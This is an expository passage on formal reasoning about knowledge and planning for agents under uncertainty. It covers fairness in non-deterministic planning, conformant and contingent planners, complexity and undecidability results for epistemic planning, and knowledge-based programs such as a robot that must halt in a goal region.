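KHowInM has the same two rules as KHowEC but considers only the readings that M produces. If the tree in M needs three chops, the agent sees it standing twice and then sees it down, so the loop finishes after six steps. The loop also finishes in every other model, so KHowET holds (the T stands for *truth* in the model).

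This does not give the agent any extra information. Its theory and readings must still imply each next action, and M supplies only the new readings. The order of the quantifiers changes, so the run must end in every model, but no single limit on its length has to hold for all of them. KHowET accepts the loop as well as everything that KHowEC accepts.

KHowET covers only programs without open choices. If a program lets the agent pick one of two doors, each model has a successful choice, but it may differ between models. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2003), in *On Deliberation under Incomplete Information and the Inadequacy of Entailment and Consistency-Based Formalizations*, therefore require a single program that has no open choices and works in every model.

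A good definition must also reject loops that may never end. In the 2006 paper, Sardina and colleagues add the possibility that the "tree" is really a steel lamp post. The repaired definition then rejects every plan, because no plan succeeds if the agent is chopping at a lamp post. But the diagram of belief sets is the same with or without this possibility. It has the same three belief sets (the agent knows the tree is standing, knows it is down, or does not know), and the same actions lead from one to another. A planner that works only from this diagram cannot distinguish the solvable problem from the unsolvable one.

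### Strong plans, strong cyclic plans and fairness

Research on *fully observable non-deterministic* (FOND) planning approaches loops differently. The agent always sees the current state, but an action can have several outcomes. *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (2003) distinguishes plans that have a chance of success (*weak*), plans that guarantee it (*strong*) and plans that reach the goal by repeated trial and error (*strong cyclic*). Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2022), in *FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, define the last two as follows:

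- A policy is a strong solution if every run under it reaches the goal.
- It is a strong cyclic solution if the goal remains reachable, under the policy, from every state the policy can lead to.

In the simplest FOND version of the example, the tree is either standing or down, and chopping a standing tree can lead to either state. "Chop until the tree is down" is a strong cyclic solution, because the tree can always fall at the next chop. It is not a strong solution, because the tree might never fall. Strong solutions never return to the same state, so their length is bounded, like that of the programs KHowEC accepts.

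A strong cyclic solution is certain to reach the goal only under an assumption of *fairness*. A run is fair if every state that occurs infinitely often is followed infinitely often by each of its possible successors. Rodriguez and colleagues prove that a policy is a strong cyclic solution exactly when all its fair runs reach the goal. A fair run that never ended would have to visit every state reachable from the ones it kept returning to, including the goal. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018) state in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* that earlier work had discussed this assumption only informally or left it out of the formal problem description.

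The lamp post shows why this matters. Strong cyclic planning produces the same plan with the same guarantee whether or not a lamp post is possible, since fairness simply assumes that the "tree" will fall. De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina (2010), in *Generalized Planning with Loops under Strong Fairness Constraints*, compare a mechanical slot machine with an electronic one that may have a bug. Both machines have the same possible outcomes, but a player is certain to win eventually only on the mechanical one. They therefore let the designer state which outcomes of which actions are fair. For the tree, the constraint is:

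> □◇(act = chop) → □◇down

The symbol □◇ means "infinitely often". If the agent chops infinitely often, the tree must be down infinitely often, which rules out endless chopping at a standing tree. The outcome "still standing" has no such constraint, because a felled tree stays down.

Sometimes we can instead show that a plan terminates by tracking a quantity that its loop lowers. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a test called SIEVE for plans that raise and lower quantities by unknown amounts. If a quantity cannot fall below zero and its decreases cannot become arbitrarily small, a loop that lowers it and never raises it must end. Our loop passes the test because each chop lowers the number of chops remaining. It would fail if the agent also watered the tree in every round, thickening the trunk.

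Assuming that outcomes are fair is also weaker than assuming that they are random. In *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning in Nondeterministic Domains*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020) show that the two assumptions are interchangeable if the goal is to reach a state, but not for every goal about the order of events. For example, suppose a cart moves from the middle of a track to the left or right end, and then back to the middle. If it alternates between the ends forever, each outcome occurs infinitely often, so the run is fair. But the cart never visits the left end twice in succession, which it would do with probability 1 if the direction were random. Several published algorithms were incorrect under fairness because they did not account for this difference.

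### What a verifier must know about the environment

Proving that the loop ends requires an assumption about the tree as well as a list of each action's possible outcomes. The choice of assumption determines what the verifier can prove.

| Assumption | What follows for the loop | Could a finite run refute the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Any chop may or may not fell the tree | The agent always knows its next action, but the loop may never end | No |
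| The tree falls after at most N chops | The loop ends within 2N steps | Yes, if the tree is still standing after N chops |
| The tree falls after some finite number of chops | The loop ends, but with no limit on its length | No |
| Each chop at a standing tree fells it with probability at least p > 0, whatever has happened before | The loop ends with probability 1; the tree survives k chops with probability at most (1 − p)ᵏ | No, but a long run makes it implausible |

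In the probabilistic case, p must not shrink towards zero. If the axe gets blunter, so that chop number k fells the tree with probability 1/(k + 1)², any one chop could succeed, but the tree has a one in two chance of never falling.

Without a value for N or p, the verifier cannot show that the agent will meet a deadline or stay within a budget. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) points out that fairness guarantees the agent will eventually leave a loop, but that the total cost can be arbitrarily high if every action costs something.

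A runtime monitor cannot check the assumption that the tree will eventually fall. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors can expose a wrong model through a single impossible measurement, but a tree still standing after 1,000 chops could be one that needs 1,001 or an object that will never fall, such as a lamp post. If the designer has no good reason to assume that the tree will fall, the agent can still use a *best-effort* policy. The planner *FONDANT* (2026) computes such policies, which follow a strong solution where one exists and otherwise a weak one, if available. For the tree, a best-effort policy also prescribes chopping, but it does not guarantee that the tree will fall.

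## Planning to gather information

In the airport example, the programmer could write the departures check into the program or leave it for the deliberation operator to find. Planning software always has to find such steps itself. Given the possible initial states, the available actions and the goal, it searches for a plan that an uncertain agent can follow.

*Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) describes two kinds of planning. A *conformant* planner looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible initial state and for every possible outcome of the actions. A *contingent* planner can also use sensing actions, and its plans branch on what the agent senses. If the agent has no sensors, there is nothing to branch on, so the two kinds of planning are the same.

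### Searching over belief sets

A medical example, which Bacchus and Petrick (1998), in *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge During Planning and During Execution*, take from Smith and Weld, shows how a conformant planner works. A patient is alive but may have an infection and may be dehydrated. The goal is a living patient without an infection. There are three actions:

- *Drink* hydrates the patient.
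- *Medicate* cures the infection if the patient is hydrated, and kills the patient otherwise.
- *Stain* is a test that turns blue if the patient has the infection.

The planner starts from the initial belief set, applies each action to it and continues from the results until it finds a belief set that lies inside the goal.

| Actions so far | Belief set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (infected, dry), (infected, hydrated), (healthy, dry), (healthy, hydrated) | Continue |
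| Medicate | (dead), (healthy, hydrated) | Abandon, since no action revives the patient |
| Drink | (infected, hydrated), (healthy, hydrated) | Continue |
| Drink, medicate | (healthy, hydrated) | Goal |

"Drink, medicate" is a conformant plan. The agent never finds out whether the patient had an infection, but it knows at the end that the patient has none. Without sensing, each action leads from one belief set to exactly one other, so conformant planning is ordinary planning with belief sets in place of states.

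Now suppose that the medicine also kills patients who have no infection. A sequence that includes *medicate* kills a healthy patient, and a sequence without it leaves an infected patient ill. No conformant plan exists, so the agent has to test first:

```
stain;
if blue
    then drink; medicate
    else stop
```

The search has to treat *stain* differently from the other actions because it can lead to two belief sets. If the stain turns blue, the agent is left with (infected, dry) and (infected, hydrated), and "drink, medicate" reaches the goal from both. Otherwise it is left with the two healthy states, which already satisfy the goal. In general, the planner needs to find only one successful action for each choice the agent makes, but the plan must cover every possible sensor reading. The agent can follow the finished plan because each test concerns something it has just observed.

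Bacchus and Petrick point out that plans covering every possibility are often too large. An agent can instead carry out part of a plan, see what happens, and then plan the rest. But an action such as *medicate* may make the goal permanently unachievable, so it is not always safe to act first and plan later.

### Knowing that the agent will know

A contingent plan with one branch for each possible reading is manageable when a test has two results. If the agent has to read a combination off a piece of paper and there are a million possible combinations, the plan needs a million branches, each containing the same instruction, "dial the number you have just read".

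Bacchus and Petrick avoid the branches by separating what the agent knows at *plan time* from what it knows at *run time*. At plan time, the planner records that the agent will learn the combination, but not which number it is. The agent learns the number at run time. The planner keeps the agent's knowledge in four databases. In the formulas below, K means "the agent knows that".

| Database | What it stores | Meaning of an entry |
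|---|---|---|
| Kf | Facts and known values | K(φ) |
| Kw | Conditions whose truth the agent will know | K(φ) or K(¬φ), for every instance of φ |
| Kv | Functions whose values the agent will know | There is a value v such that K(f = v) |
| LCW | Conditions for which Kf lists every true instance | K(¬φ) for every instance not on the list |

A Kv entry has the same form as Moore's premise about John and the safe, but the planner can use the entry without having the number.

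Each action has separate plan-time and run-time effects. For the safe, the plan is to read the combination and then dial it. Suppose the paper turns out to say 35-18-42:

| Action | Effect at plan time | Effect at run time |
|---|---|---|
| readComb(safe) | Add combo(safe) to Kv | Add combo(safe) = 35-18-42 to Kf |
| dialComb(safe, combo(safe)) | Add open(safe) to Kf | Dial 35-18-42; if the safe opens, add open(safe) to Kf |

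The plan-time effect of dialling applies only if the agent knows that the number it dials is the safe's combination. Here the planner has to check whether combo(safe) equals combo(safe). The two expressions are identical, so the planner can conclude that the safe will open, whatever the number is.

Dialling also has the precondition that the agent knows the value of the number it is to dial. If we remove the reading step, combo(safe) is no longer in Kv and the planner rejects the plan. Dialling an arbitrary number satisfies the precondition, but the planner cannot conclude that the safe will open. If the number happens to be right at run time, the agent then knows both that the safe is open and that it has dialled the right number.

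When it needs to, the planner can still branch on any condition in Kw. The stain test puts "infected" into Kw, so the planner can add "infected" to Kf in one branch and "not infected" in the other, and then plan each branch separately.

The LCW database (for "local closed world") lets an agent infer that a fact is false when it is missing from a list known to be complete. When a plan includes listing the files in a directory, the planner knows only that the agent will find out whether any given file is there. At run time, the agent adds the files it finds to Kf and records in LCW that the list is complete. It then knows that any file not on the list is not in the directory.

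### What the databases leave out

A belief set over n independent unknown facts contains 2ⁿ states, whereas Kf omits those facts. This makes Kf more compact, but it cannot store "one of these is true". Suppose there are three doors with a treasure behind one of them, and the agent sees monsters behind doors 1 and 2. In a belief set, only the state with the treasure behind door 3 remains. The databases record that the treasure is not behind door 1 or door 2, but contain nothing from which to infer that it is behind door 3.

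The databases also lose connections between facts. In the original medical example, suppose the agent medicates without giving the patient a drink. In the belief set, the patient either was not hydrated and is now dead, or was hydrated and is still alive, so an agent that finds the patient alive can conclude that the patient was hydrated. The databases record only that the agent no longer knows whether the patient is alive. A designer can write either conclusion into the effects of an action, but has to think of it beforehand.

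The inference procedure is *sound*, meaning everything it concludes follows from the databases. It is not *complete*, so it may return "unknown" even when the answer follows from them. A planner that relies on it can therefore miss plans that exist.

Bacchus and Petrick prove that the databases are consistent as long as Kf contains no fact together with its negation and no function with two different values. Updates preserve this condition, for example by deleting a function's old value when the agent stores a new one. This matters for verification because a reading that contradicts the model can overwrite what the agent "knew" before, whereas with belief sets the error could show up as an empty set.

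### How hard the search can become

A planner usually receives a compact description using variables such as "infected" and "hydrated" instead of a list of states. With n such variables there are 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states. Ten variables give 1,024 states, but the number of sets has 309 digits.

Haslum and Jonsson use this count to bound the length of a conformant plan. A plan never needs to visit the same belief set twice, so if a plan exists, there is one with at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm can guess such a plan one action at a time while storing only the current belief set and a step counter, each of which takes memory exponential in n. They also prove that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory, so no method can do fundamentally better in the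 worst case.

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, settled the remaining case, in which the agent has some sensors but cannot observe everything. His summary covers problems with several possible initial states:

| What the agent can observe | Each action has one outcome | Actions may have several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
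| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

PSPACE problems can be solved with polynomial memory, EXP problems in exponential time, and 2-EXP problems in doubly exponential time. Each problem is complete for its class. Rintanen allows strong cyclic plans, which may contain loops, but his lower bounds also hold for plans without loops.

The first of two sources of growth is uncertainty about the state, and Rintanen's proof shows that even a little of it can create a lot of work. He translates the run of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a planning problem. The machine's tape is exponentially long, and the problem has too few variables to store it, so it stores the position and content of only one cell. The agent does not know which cell. Each action simulates one step of the machine and is specific to the symbol under the machine's head. If the plan uses an action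 for the wrong symbol at any cell, it fails from the initial state in which that cell is the stored one. A plan that works from every initial state must therefore match the symbols on the whole tape.

The second source of complexity is branching. When actions have several possible outcomes and the agent can observe some of the results, the planner's choices alternate with the environment's, and the plan needs a continuation for each choice the environment can make. This raises the complexity of planning from PSPACE to EXP when the agent observes the full state, and from EXPSPACE to 2-EXP when it observes only part of it.

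If each action has only one outcome, sensing does not add this second kind of growth. A reading can only divide the states that the agent considered possible at the start, so the belief sets on the different branches never contain more states in total than the initial belief set.

These results describe the worst case, and some restricted problems are easier. For conformant planning, Haslum and Jonsson identify a class in which each variable is either known or independent of all the others, and every action preserves this property. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for this class, as it is when the agent knows the initial state and every action has one outcome. A list of known facts can represent each belief set in this class exactly. The medical example falls outside the class because medicating a patient who may be dry makes survival depend on hydration. Polynomial memory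 is also enough to decide whether a plan exists if the plan may have only polynomially many steps.

Allowing a small chance of failure makes the general problem harder. If a plan only has to succeed with probability at least 0.9, for example, no algorithm can always decide whether such a plan exists, even for an agent without sensors. Rintanen explains that a longer plan may succeed with a higher probability, so there is no general limit on the length of the plans an algorithm must consider.

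### Actions as updates of knowledge

A belief set describes what one agent knows about the world, but not what it knows about another agent's knowledge. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) therefore replaces belief sets with *epistemic models*. Such a model consists of possible worlds and, for each agent, links between the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

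An action has a similar structure. It consists of possible *events*, each with a precondition and an effect, and of links between the events that an agent cannot tell apart. The *product update* combines the two:

1. Form a new world (w, e) for every world w and event e such that w satisfies the precondition of e.
2. Change the facts in (w, e) according to the effect of e.
3. Link (w, e) and (v, f) for an agent if the agent can distinguish neither w from v nor e from f.

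Bolander and Andersen illustrate the difference between plan-time and run-time knowledge with an agent in front of a closed box. The model starts with two linked worlds, one where the box is full and one where it is empty. Opening the box consists of two events, "the box is open and full" and "the box is open and empty", with no link between them. The update again gives two worlds, but without the link. The planner keeps both worlds because it does not know which one will turn out to be real. The missing link means that the agent will know once it has opened the box. The model thus represents the difference directly, without a separate database.

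When there are several agents, some may see an event that others miss. In a test that psychologists use with children, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, and Ann moves it to a box while a child watches. For the child, the real event is that Ann moves the marble, but a link for Sally connects this event to one in which the marble stays put. After the update, the child knows where the marble is and knows that Sally does not.

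### Why several agents make planning undecidable

Bolander and Andersen prove that, for a single agent, an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. If two worlds agree on all facts and the agent cannot tell them apart, the planner can merge them as duplicates. This leaves only finitely many different models, so a search through all of them must end.

With several agents, two worlds can agree on all facts and still differ in what one agent knows about another's knowledge. This knowledge about knowledge can nest to any depth. In one example, a philosopher remembers that he has left his car's lights on, which means that the battery is flat. At each step, he can tell a computer scientist that the lights are on, tell a mathematician the same, or switch the lights off. Neither the computer scientist nor the mathematician can distinguish a message to the other from the lights being switched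 off.

Suppose the philosopher tells the computer scientist about the battery first and then tells the mathematician. The mathematician can reason that the lights must still be on, so the philosopher's first action was not to switch them off. It was not a message to the mathematician either, so it must have been a message to the computer scientist. The mathematician now knows that the computer scientist knows about the battery, but the computer scientist does not know that the mathematician knows this. Each further pair of messages adds two levels of "knows that", and the models grow without limit.

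A model that can grow without limit can store the tape of a Turing machine. In Bolander and Andersen's proof, each used cell of the tape becomes a world. Links for two agents alternate along the tape, so one agent cannot tell cell 1 from cell 2, the other cannot tell cell 2 from cell 3, and so on. Each action carries out one step of the machine and adds a world when the machine needs a new cell. The goal is that some world contains the machine's halting state, so a plan exists exactly if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts, so none can decide for every planning problem whether a plan exists. The proof fails for one agent because an agent that can tell neither 1 from 2 nor 2 from 3 cannot tell 1 from 3, so all the cells would be linked to each other and the order of the tape would be lost.

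A breadth-first search will still find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. A verifier can still check a given plan by applying the updates one after another and testing whether the goal holds at the end.

Growth alone does not make the problem undecidable. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) lists known results for restricted versions, in which decidability depends on the preconditions of the actions. Preconditions can differ in their levels of knowledge. "The box is full" refers only to facts, "Ann knows that the box is full" has one level of knowledge, and "Bob knows that Ann knows that the box is full" has two.

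| Preconditions may contain | Actions may change facts | Can an algorithm decide whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Yes | Yes |
| Up to one level of knowledge | Yes | No |
| Up to two levels of knowledge | No | No |
| Up to one level of knowledge | No | No |

Achilleos proved the last row, which had been open. He uses Post's correspondence problem, the problem of deciding whether copies of given pairs of strings can be arranged so that the upper strings and the lower strings spell the same text. In his translation, a plan first builds two chains of worlds, one for each text, and then removes matching symbols from their ends. It succeeds only if both chains disappear. The proof covers two or more agents, and also a single agent that may fail to know what it does not know. The problem remains decidable for a single agent that always knows what it does not know.

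The problem also stays decidable if at most one event of each action can happen in any given world, because the models then never grow. Bolander and Andersen note that this restriction still allows sensing actions and public announcements.

### A learned guide for the search

Planners for the general problem exist despite these results, but they are slow. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani, 2025) attributes this partly to the lack of good heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal. Without them, a planner has to search blindly.

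Their planner, *deep*, learns these estimates. It first explores planning problems and records each epistemic model it encounters and that model's distance from the nearest goal. A graph neural network, which takes nodes and links as input, then learns to predict this distance when given a model and the goal. In a new problem, the planner always continues from the model with the shortest predicted distance. Briglia and colleagues compared this with breadth-first search on several benchmarks and report that it scales better. They tried three ways to encode worlds for the network, and giving each world a number computed from its facts worked best.

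The network determines only the order of the search. The planner still computes every update exactly and tests the goal on the resulting model, so a poor prediction slows the search but cannot make the planner accept a failing plan.

### Logics of knowing how

Conformant and contingent plans can both be used to define "the agent knows how to achieve φ". *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015) introduces a single operator for this phrase, based on conformant planning, which requires a fixed sequence of actions that cannot fail given the initial uncertainty. *Knowing How to Plan* (Li and Wang, 2021) uses a more general framework that allows different notions of a plan. Its formula Khᵢ φ means that there is a plan that agent i knows will ensure φ. The plan may branch on what the agent knows, but it must always terminate. As in the definition of *Can*, the same plan must work in every state the agent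 considers possible.

Because knowing how is part of the language, a goal can mention it. In Li and Wang's main example, a patient has a symptom with two possible causes, each of which needs a different treatment. Doctor 1 has the only scanner. Doctor 2 can interpret the scan and give either treatment. Before the scan, the following holds:

> ¬Kh₁ cured ∧ ¬Kh₂ cured ∧ Kh₁ Kh₂ cured

Neither doctor knows how to cure the patient, but doctor 1 knows how to bring about a situation in which doctor 2 knows how. The formula does not imply that doctor 2 will then treat the patient, which depends on doctor 2's cooperation. This avoids the difficulty that Lespérance met with agents that have to predict each other's choices. In the same language, Kh₁(φ ∧ ¬Kh₂ ¬φ) means that agent 1 knows how to achieve φ in such a way that an opponent, agent 2, will not know how to make it false.

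Li and Wang give an algorithm that checks such formulas in time polynomial in the size of a finite model that lists every state and every agent's links. This is consistent with the complexity results because such a model already contains the belief sets, as groups of linked states. A planner that starts from a compact description would first have to build the model, which can be exponentially larger than the description or, with several agents, infinite.

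## Specifications that refer to what the agent knows

The first plan for the two doors failed because its test, "if the treasure is behind door 1", concerned the world. A designer can make the test concern the agent instead:

> If you know that the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1. If you know that it is behind door 2, go through door 2. Otherwise look through the window, and start again.

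The agent can evaluate these tests because it always knows what it knows. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced such *knowledge-based programs* in their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). Unlike an epistemically feasible program, which tests facts about the world, a knowledge-based program needs no proof that the agent will know those facts in time. But it doesn't specify how the agent gets its knowledge. If we changed its last line, the program above would suit an agent that hears through the door instead of looking. Before a machine can run such a program, someone has to find conditions on the agent's observations or memory that hold exactly when the agent has the required knowledge.

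### A robot that must halt in the right place

A standard example from the textbook opens Gammie (2025), *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments*. A robot starts at position 0 on a number line and should come to rest at 2, 3 or 4. In each time step the environment either pushes it one position to the right or leaves it where it is. A sensor shows the position with an error of at most one. The robot can do only one thing, which is to halt. Its program is:

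> If you know that you are in the goal region, halt. Otherwise do nothing.

To implement this, we need a rule about sensor readings. On a reading of 3, the robot is at 2, 3 or 4, so it knows it is in the goal region. On a reading of 2, it might still be at 1, so it must not halt. Readings of 4 and 5 are harder. The sensor alone would allow positions 5 and 6, which lie outside the goal region, but whether the robot can ever reach 5 depends on what it does at 4.

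Gammie's rule is to halt on any reading of at least 3. A robot at 4 reads 3, 4 or 5, so it always halts there and never reaches 5. A reading of 4 therefore means the robot is at 3 or 4, and a reading of 5 means it is at 4. In both cases the robot knows it is in the goal region, as the program requires.

If the robot's knowledge depends only on its current reading, a second rule, halting only on a reading of 3, also fits the program. Under this rule, a robot at 4 may read 4, carry on and be pushed to 5. A reading of 4 therefore no longer guarantees that the robot is in the goal region, so the robot is right not to halt.

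| Reading | Possible positions if the robot halts on 3 or more | Does it know? | Possible positions if it halts only on 3 | Does it know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | No | 0, 1, 2 | No |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | No | 1, 2, 3 | No |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 3, 4 | Yes | 3, 4, 5 | No |
| 5 | 4 | Yes | 4, 5, 6 | No |

Neither rule halts the robot outside the goal region. But if the environment keeps pushing the robot, the first rule always halts it by position 4, whereas under the second it may move past the region and never halt.

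Giving the robot a clock rules out the second rule. At time 4, the robot cannot be beyond position 4, so if it reads 4 or 5, it knows it is in the goal region and must halt. It therefore cannot be at 5 at time 5, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Remembering earlier readings as well would not let it halt any sooner, because the robot never moves left and so can rule out position 1 only once it has had a reading of at least 3.

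### Programs with no implementation, one or several

The two rules are possible because the definition is circular. What the agent knows depends on which runs are possible, which depends on what the agent does, which depends on what it knows. In *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs*, Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023) look for interpretations in which the agent's knowledge and the set of possible runs agree.

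Such an interpretation does not always exist. For example, an agent might be unable to see a lamp, have no clock and keep no record of its actions. The lamp is off at the start.

| Program | Consistent interpretations |
|---|---|
| If you know that the lamp is off, switch it on | None |
| If you think the lamp may be on, switch it on | Two |
| If you think the lamp may be off, switch it on | One |

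Suppose the first program never switches the lamp on. Then the lamp is off in every situation the program can produce, so the agent knows that it is off and has to switch it on. If the program does switch the lamp on, the agent cannot rule out that the lamp is already on, so it does not know that the lamp is off and never switches it on. Either assumption leads to a contradiction. With the second program, each assumption leads to the behaviour it assumes. In the third, the agent always considers it possible that the lamp is off, because it was off at the start, so the agent switches it on.

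Knapp and colleagues resolve the circularity, where they can, by working from two sides. They keep one list of states that the program must be able to reach and another of states that it may be able to reach. In one of their examples, a hidden variable x starts at 0 and the agent has three options:

- If it knows that x is not 1, it may set x to 3.
- If it knows that x is not 3, it may set x to 2.
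- It may set x to 1 in any case.

The last option has no test, so the program can definitely reach x = 1. The agent therefore does not know that x is not 1, which rules out the first option and with it x = 3. The agent then knows that x is not 3, so x = 2 is reachable too. The two lists now match, and both contain 0, 1 and 2. For the first two lamp programs the lists never match, because "on" stays on the list of possible states but never joins the list of necessary ones. The method does not guess, so it also leaves undecided some programs that have exactly one consistent interpretation.

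Fagin and his co-authors proved that an implementation always exists, and is essentially unique, if every agent can tell the time. An agent with a clock compares its situation only with others at the same time. The initial states determine what it knows at time 0, this determines what it does, and its actions determine which situations are possible at time 1. The same reasoning applies at each later time without circularity, provided that the tests do not refer to the future. With a clock, even the first lamp program has an implementation, in which the agent knows at time 0 that the lamp is off and switches it on.

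A clock is sufficient to give a specification only one consistent interpretation, but it is not necessary. It is enough that whenever an agent doesn't know something, a situation that explains its ignorance could already have arisen. Knapp and colleagues give the example of a sender and a receiver with an unreliable connection. The sender repeats a bit until it knows that the receiver knows it. Once the receiver knows the bit, it sends acknowledgements until it knows that the sender has learnt this. Neither has a clock, but there is still only one consistent interpretation. The sender stops when an acknowledgement arrives, while the receiver goes on acknowledging for ever because it never finds out whether one has arrived.

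Gammie gives an algorithm that turns knowledge-based programs for finite environments with a clock into ordinary finite-state machines, and proves it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The algorithm automatically finds an implementation for the robot.

Even when a knowledge-based program has a unique implementation, giving the agent more information can make a property that held before false. This cannot happen with an ordinary program, because ruling out some initial states only removes runs, and whatever was true of all runs remains true. But if we tell the agent in front of the doors that the treasure is behind door 1, it goes straight in, and "the agent looks through the window before it enters" is no longer true. Halpern (2000), in *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications*, distinguishes two definitions of this kind of monotonicity, which agree for ordinary programs.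 Knowledge-based programs satisfy only the first, and he argues that this is a feature rather than a problem. That seems right in the doors example, since an agent that already knows where the treasure is has no reason to look.

### Short programs that are expensive to check

Knowledge tests can make a plan much shorter. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains* (Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Minesweeper, in which a player has to clear every square that has no mine. Clearing a square reveals how many of its neighbours contain mines. The paper's program loops through the board and clears each square that the player knows is free of mines, until the player knows that the game is won.

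In their example, a board with four rows and three columns contains two mines, and the player starts with a clue that both are next to the middle square of the third row. Neither mine can be in the first row, so the program clears that row, and the new clues show which squares are safe to clear next. A policy that branches on observations would need separate instructions for the different clues that might appear.

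The two kinds of plan can solve the same problems, because we can write out a terminating knowledge-based program as an ordinary branching plan. The ordinary plan may be exponentially larger, but it is easier to execute because the agent only has to look up what it has observed. To evaluate a test in a knowledge-based program, the agent has to work out whether a statement follows from everything it has learnt. Zanuttini and colleagues show that the number of calls to a satisfiability solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true) needed for one step of execution grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. They consider this acceptable for many applications because modern solvers are fast.

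Verification also becomes harder. In *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, Lang and Zanuttini (2012) study how hard it is to decide whether a given program always ends with the agent knowing that the goal holds. Simulating one failing run is enough to prove that an ordinary plan without loops fails, so verifying such plans is in the class coNP. For a knowledge-based program without loops, the sensor readings of a failing run can still be given, but checking the run also requires solving a logical problem at every knowledge test. This puts verification one level higher, in the class Π₂ᵖ.

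Checking whether a program achieves a goal about what the agent knows is Π₂ᵖ-hard in general, by the following reduction. Let φ be a formula over the variables x₁, …, xₚ and y₁, …, y_q. The program senses x₁ to xₚ one after another, and the goal is that the agent still considers φ possible at the end. The program succeeds if and only if, for all values of the x variables, some values of the y variables make φ true. Deciding whether statements of this form are true is the standard Π₂ᵖ-hard problem.

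With loops, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, the same class as conformant planning. An ordinary plan with n variables and a text of length m has at most m · 2ⁿ configurations, so it either stops within that many steps or runs forever. A knowledge-based program can also distinguish between belief sets, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ of them. Lang and Zanuttini construct a short program that runs for about that many steps before it stops.

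### Knowledge over time

A specification can refer to knowledge even if the program does not. *Epistemic temporal logic* combines the operator K ("the agent knows") with operators for time, such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). For the robot, three useful formulas are:

- □(halted → goal): the robot is never at rest outside the goal region.
- ◇halted: the robot eventually halts.
- □(K goal → □ K goal): once the robot knows that it is in the goal region, it knows this for ever.

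The first two concern the world, and an outside observer could check them without considering what the robot knows. Whether the third is true depends on how much the robot remembers. Suppose the robot follows the rule "halt on 3 or more", reads 3 while at position 2, and halts. After that, the sensor may show 1 or 2.

| What the robot has to go on | What it considers possible | Does it always continue to know? |
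|---|---|---|
| Current reading | Every reachable situation with this reading, at any time | No, it could be at 1 |
| Current reading and a clock | Every situation at this time with this reading | No, it could have had few pushes and be at 1 |
| All readings and actions so far | Every situation compatible with the observation history | Yes |

The robot needs only one bit of memory here, not perfect recall. It halts only in the goal region, so recording whether it has halted is enough.

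A verifier has to make the same choice about memory, and it affects how hard checking is. If knowledge depends on the current observation, the verifier can compute the reachable states once and group those that look the same to the agent. K φ holds in a state if φ holds in every state in its group. This is fast for a model that lists all its states. If a set of concurrent programs describes the model compactly, checking is PSPACE-complete for CTLK, a logic that combines knowledge with branching time.

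With perfect recall, two runs can end in the same state but leave the agent with different knowledge, so the verifier must track pairs of a state and a belief set. A model with n states can have up to n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ such pairs, since the actual state must belong to the belief set. For nested statements about several agents, such as "Ann knows that Bob knows", extending this method requires tracking sets of possible belief sets as well, and each further level of nesting can add another exponential. Gammie's compiler handles perfect recall for a single agent, and for several agents in environments where they communicate by broadcast.

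We can use the same logic to check an implementation of a knowledge-based program. We take a candidate rule, such as "halt on 3 or more", generate all its runs, and test whether the robot halts exactly when it knows it is in the goal region. The candidate rule determines the set of runs, so the circularity does not arise.

### When acting requires knowing

The cash machine had to refuse Alice because of the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, which Moses proves for a precisely defined kind of action. An agent's *local state* is the information it can use to decide what to do. An action is *conscious* if the local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. The theorem is:

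> If α is a conscious action for an agent and ψ is true whenever the agent does α, then the agent knows ψ whenever it does α.

The proof generalises the argument about Alice. If the agent did α without knowing ψ, there would be a possible situation in which it had the same local state but ψ was false. Because α is conscious, the agent would do α there too, which contradicts the assumption about ψ.

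The theorem applies only to conscious actions. Suppose John guesses a combination, dials it and opens the safe. The number had to be right for the safe to open, but John did not know it was right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because "opening the safe" is not a conscious action for John. In another situation that he could not have distinguished from this one, he would have dialled the same number and the safe would have stayed closed. "Dialling 35-18-42" is a conscious action. If a specification allowed him to dial only the right combination, he would have to know which one it was.

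The theorem applies to every implementation, whether or not its designer thought about knowledge. If a robot with the sensor described above must never halt outside the goal region, no controller can let it halt on a reading of 2 unless it has already had a higher reading. But knowledge is only a necessary condition for acting. A robot that never halts also satisfies its specification, and a cash machine that never pays anyone satisfies its own.

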